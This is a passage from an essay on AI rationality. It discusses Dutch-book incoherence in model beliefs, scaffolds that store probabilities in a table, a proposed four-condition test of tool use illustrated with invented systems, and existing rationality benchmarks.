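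The same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two.

Preferences have a similar problem. Suppose the model puts 40% confidence on the ranking ABC, from best to worst, and 20% each on BCA, CAB and CBA. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 60% confidence. It would pay a small fee for every swap and end up where it started. Goldstein adds that picking words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, makes the incoherence worse.

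A reasoning model can do the averaging as well as a calculator can. Once it has written out the sum for A, it should be almost certain that the answer is 0.21 if it is good at predicting the next word. Goldstein considers models that are certain about likelihoods and replies that training favours spread-out predictions. That is plausible for a model that answers immediately, but much less so for one that has just written out the calculation. The larger difficulty is that the model may start from different views in a new conversation, or weight them differently.

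Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers, and current models do much better then. But its answers may still depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the model treats each answer as settled. If it is asked about A first, it answers 30%, then 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If it is asked about "A or B" first, it answers 30%, which rules out view 1, so A can be only 10% or 20%. Someone with access to both conversations could sell the model bets on A and B in one and buy a bet on "A or B" from it in the other, and the model would still lose $40.

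The scaffold could fix this by storing its beliefs in one table, with 21% for A, 25% for B and 54% for neither, and calculating every answer from it. The answers would then be coherent across conversations and regardless of the order of the questions. Storing one value for each option would also prevent circular preferences, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

This is a good answer to Goldstein for systems, but only if the model matches each question to the right entries and the software places bets using the stored numbers, not whatever the model writes about them. New events also need new entries, and new evidence must change the table by Bayes' rule. Even then, the 21% can be wrong. The table is a version of Otto's notebook, and a model that loses access to it is vulnerable to the same losing bets as before. Goldstein's argument therefore counts against models that answer separate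 questions directly, but it doesn't show that a system built around such a model must be incoherent.

### A test with four conditions

Testing a system only with tools that work can't separate the model's contribution from the tools'. A better procedure keeps the model and scaffold the same and changes only the tool:

- **No tool.** The model answers a set of hard questions unaided.
- **Correct tool.** It answers the same questions with a tool that works.
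- **Faulty tool.** The tool returns false values for those questions without an error message.
- **Unnecessary tool.** The model answers easy questions with a tool available, and its score is compared with its score on them without one.

Testers should choose the easy questions from separate runs, so that lucky answers don't inflate the baseline. They should mix faulty results with correct ones, since a model that sees only faults may learn to distrust every result. The false values should range from plausible to absurd, because accepting a plausible one can be reasonable. Testers also need a log of the calls and warnings to explain the scores.

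Suppose that two invented systems, Ash and Birch, take the test:

| Condition | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 85% | 60% |
| Correct tool | 92% | 92% |
| Faulty tool | 34% | 54% |
| Unnecessary tool (98% without it) | 97% | 89% |

The systems look equally good when the tool is correct. The remaining 8% error rate then comes from other causes, such as missed tool calls, wrong formulations or misread results. The systems may make different errors, which can be checked only in the log.

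Without the interpreter, Ash loses 7 points and Birch loses 32, so an outage would hurt Birch's performance more.

The faulty-tool scores need to be compared with the scores without a tool. Out of every 100 questions, Ash answers 85 correctly alone and 34 with the faulty tool, while Birch answers 60 correctly alone and 54 with the faulty tool. If neither system uses a false result to reach a right answer it would otherwise have missed, Ash keeps 40% of its correct answers and Birch keeps 90%. Birch is worse at calculating but much better at judging results, which is the separation between capacity and disposition that Stanovich describes in people.

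Ash scores 1 point lower when given the unnecessary tool, and Birch scores 9 points lower. Birch may be calling the tool needlessly, or the tool's presence alone may keep it from giving correct answers it would otherwise give, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the anemometer. A model can evidently be good at judging a tool's results but bad at judging when the tool is relevant.

Which system is better depends on where it will work. Let $e$ be the share of easy questions and $f$ the share of hard questions on which the tool is faulty. Ash gains 8 points on the easy questions and loses 20 on the faulty ones, so it is more accurate overall when

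$$8e > 20f(1-e)$$

If one question in ten is easy, Ash does better as long as the tool fails on fewer than about 4% of the hard questions. With an ordinary interpreter, the system that judges results badly would be the better choice, at least if all mistakes are equally serious.

The four scores still describe whole systems. To find out whether Birch's caution comes from its model, a tester could move Birch's model into Ash's scaffold and repeat the test. If the model starts to accept false results, the caution probably came from something in Birch's scaffold, such as a compulsory check.

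### What existing benchmarks measure

General tests of rationality mostly judge the model alone. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi asked models to solve psychologists' puzzles. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider range of tests, from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour. The models take the tests as human participants would, and none of the benchmark's listed measures involves an outside tool. Zhou and colleagues found a high level of rationality overall, especially in larger models.

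The tests cover base-rate neglect, the mistake in the clerk's faulty program. A model that avoids this mistake on a questionnaire may still leave out the base rate when it writes a program, and the benchmark can't detect that.

It also measures thinking dispositions with questionnaires such as the Actively Open-Minded Thinking Scale, in which models describe themselves. These self-descriptions are weak evidence of how the models behave. In the study by Li, Yue and colleagues, GPT-5 usually recognised that a task needed no tool but often used one anyway. The unnecessary-tool condition measures this behaviour directly.

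The survey by Jiang and colleagues treats rationality as a property of the whole system. It defines an agent as anything from a single model to a group of models with tools and databases, and it credits tools with making agents more consistent and less sensitive to irrelevant context. In one of its examples, a model passes only the names of the relevant objects to an image-detection tool instead of the whole question, though the model still has to choose the right names. The survey acknowledges that the field lacks adequate ways to measure agents' rationality.

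Two studies of tool use come closer to the four-condition test, but each covers only some of the conditions. Yang, Song and colleagues tested the same models unaided, with correct results and with false results, while Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues studied unnecessary tools. The studies used different questions and largely different models, so they can't show whether models that resist false results also avoid using unnecessary tools.
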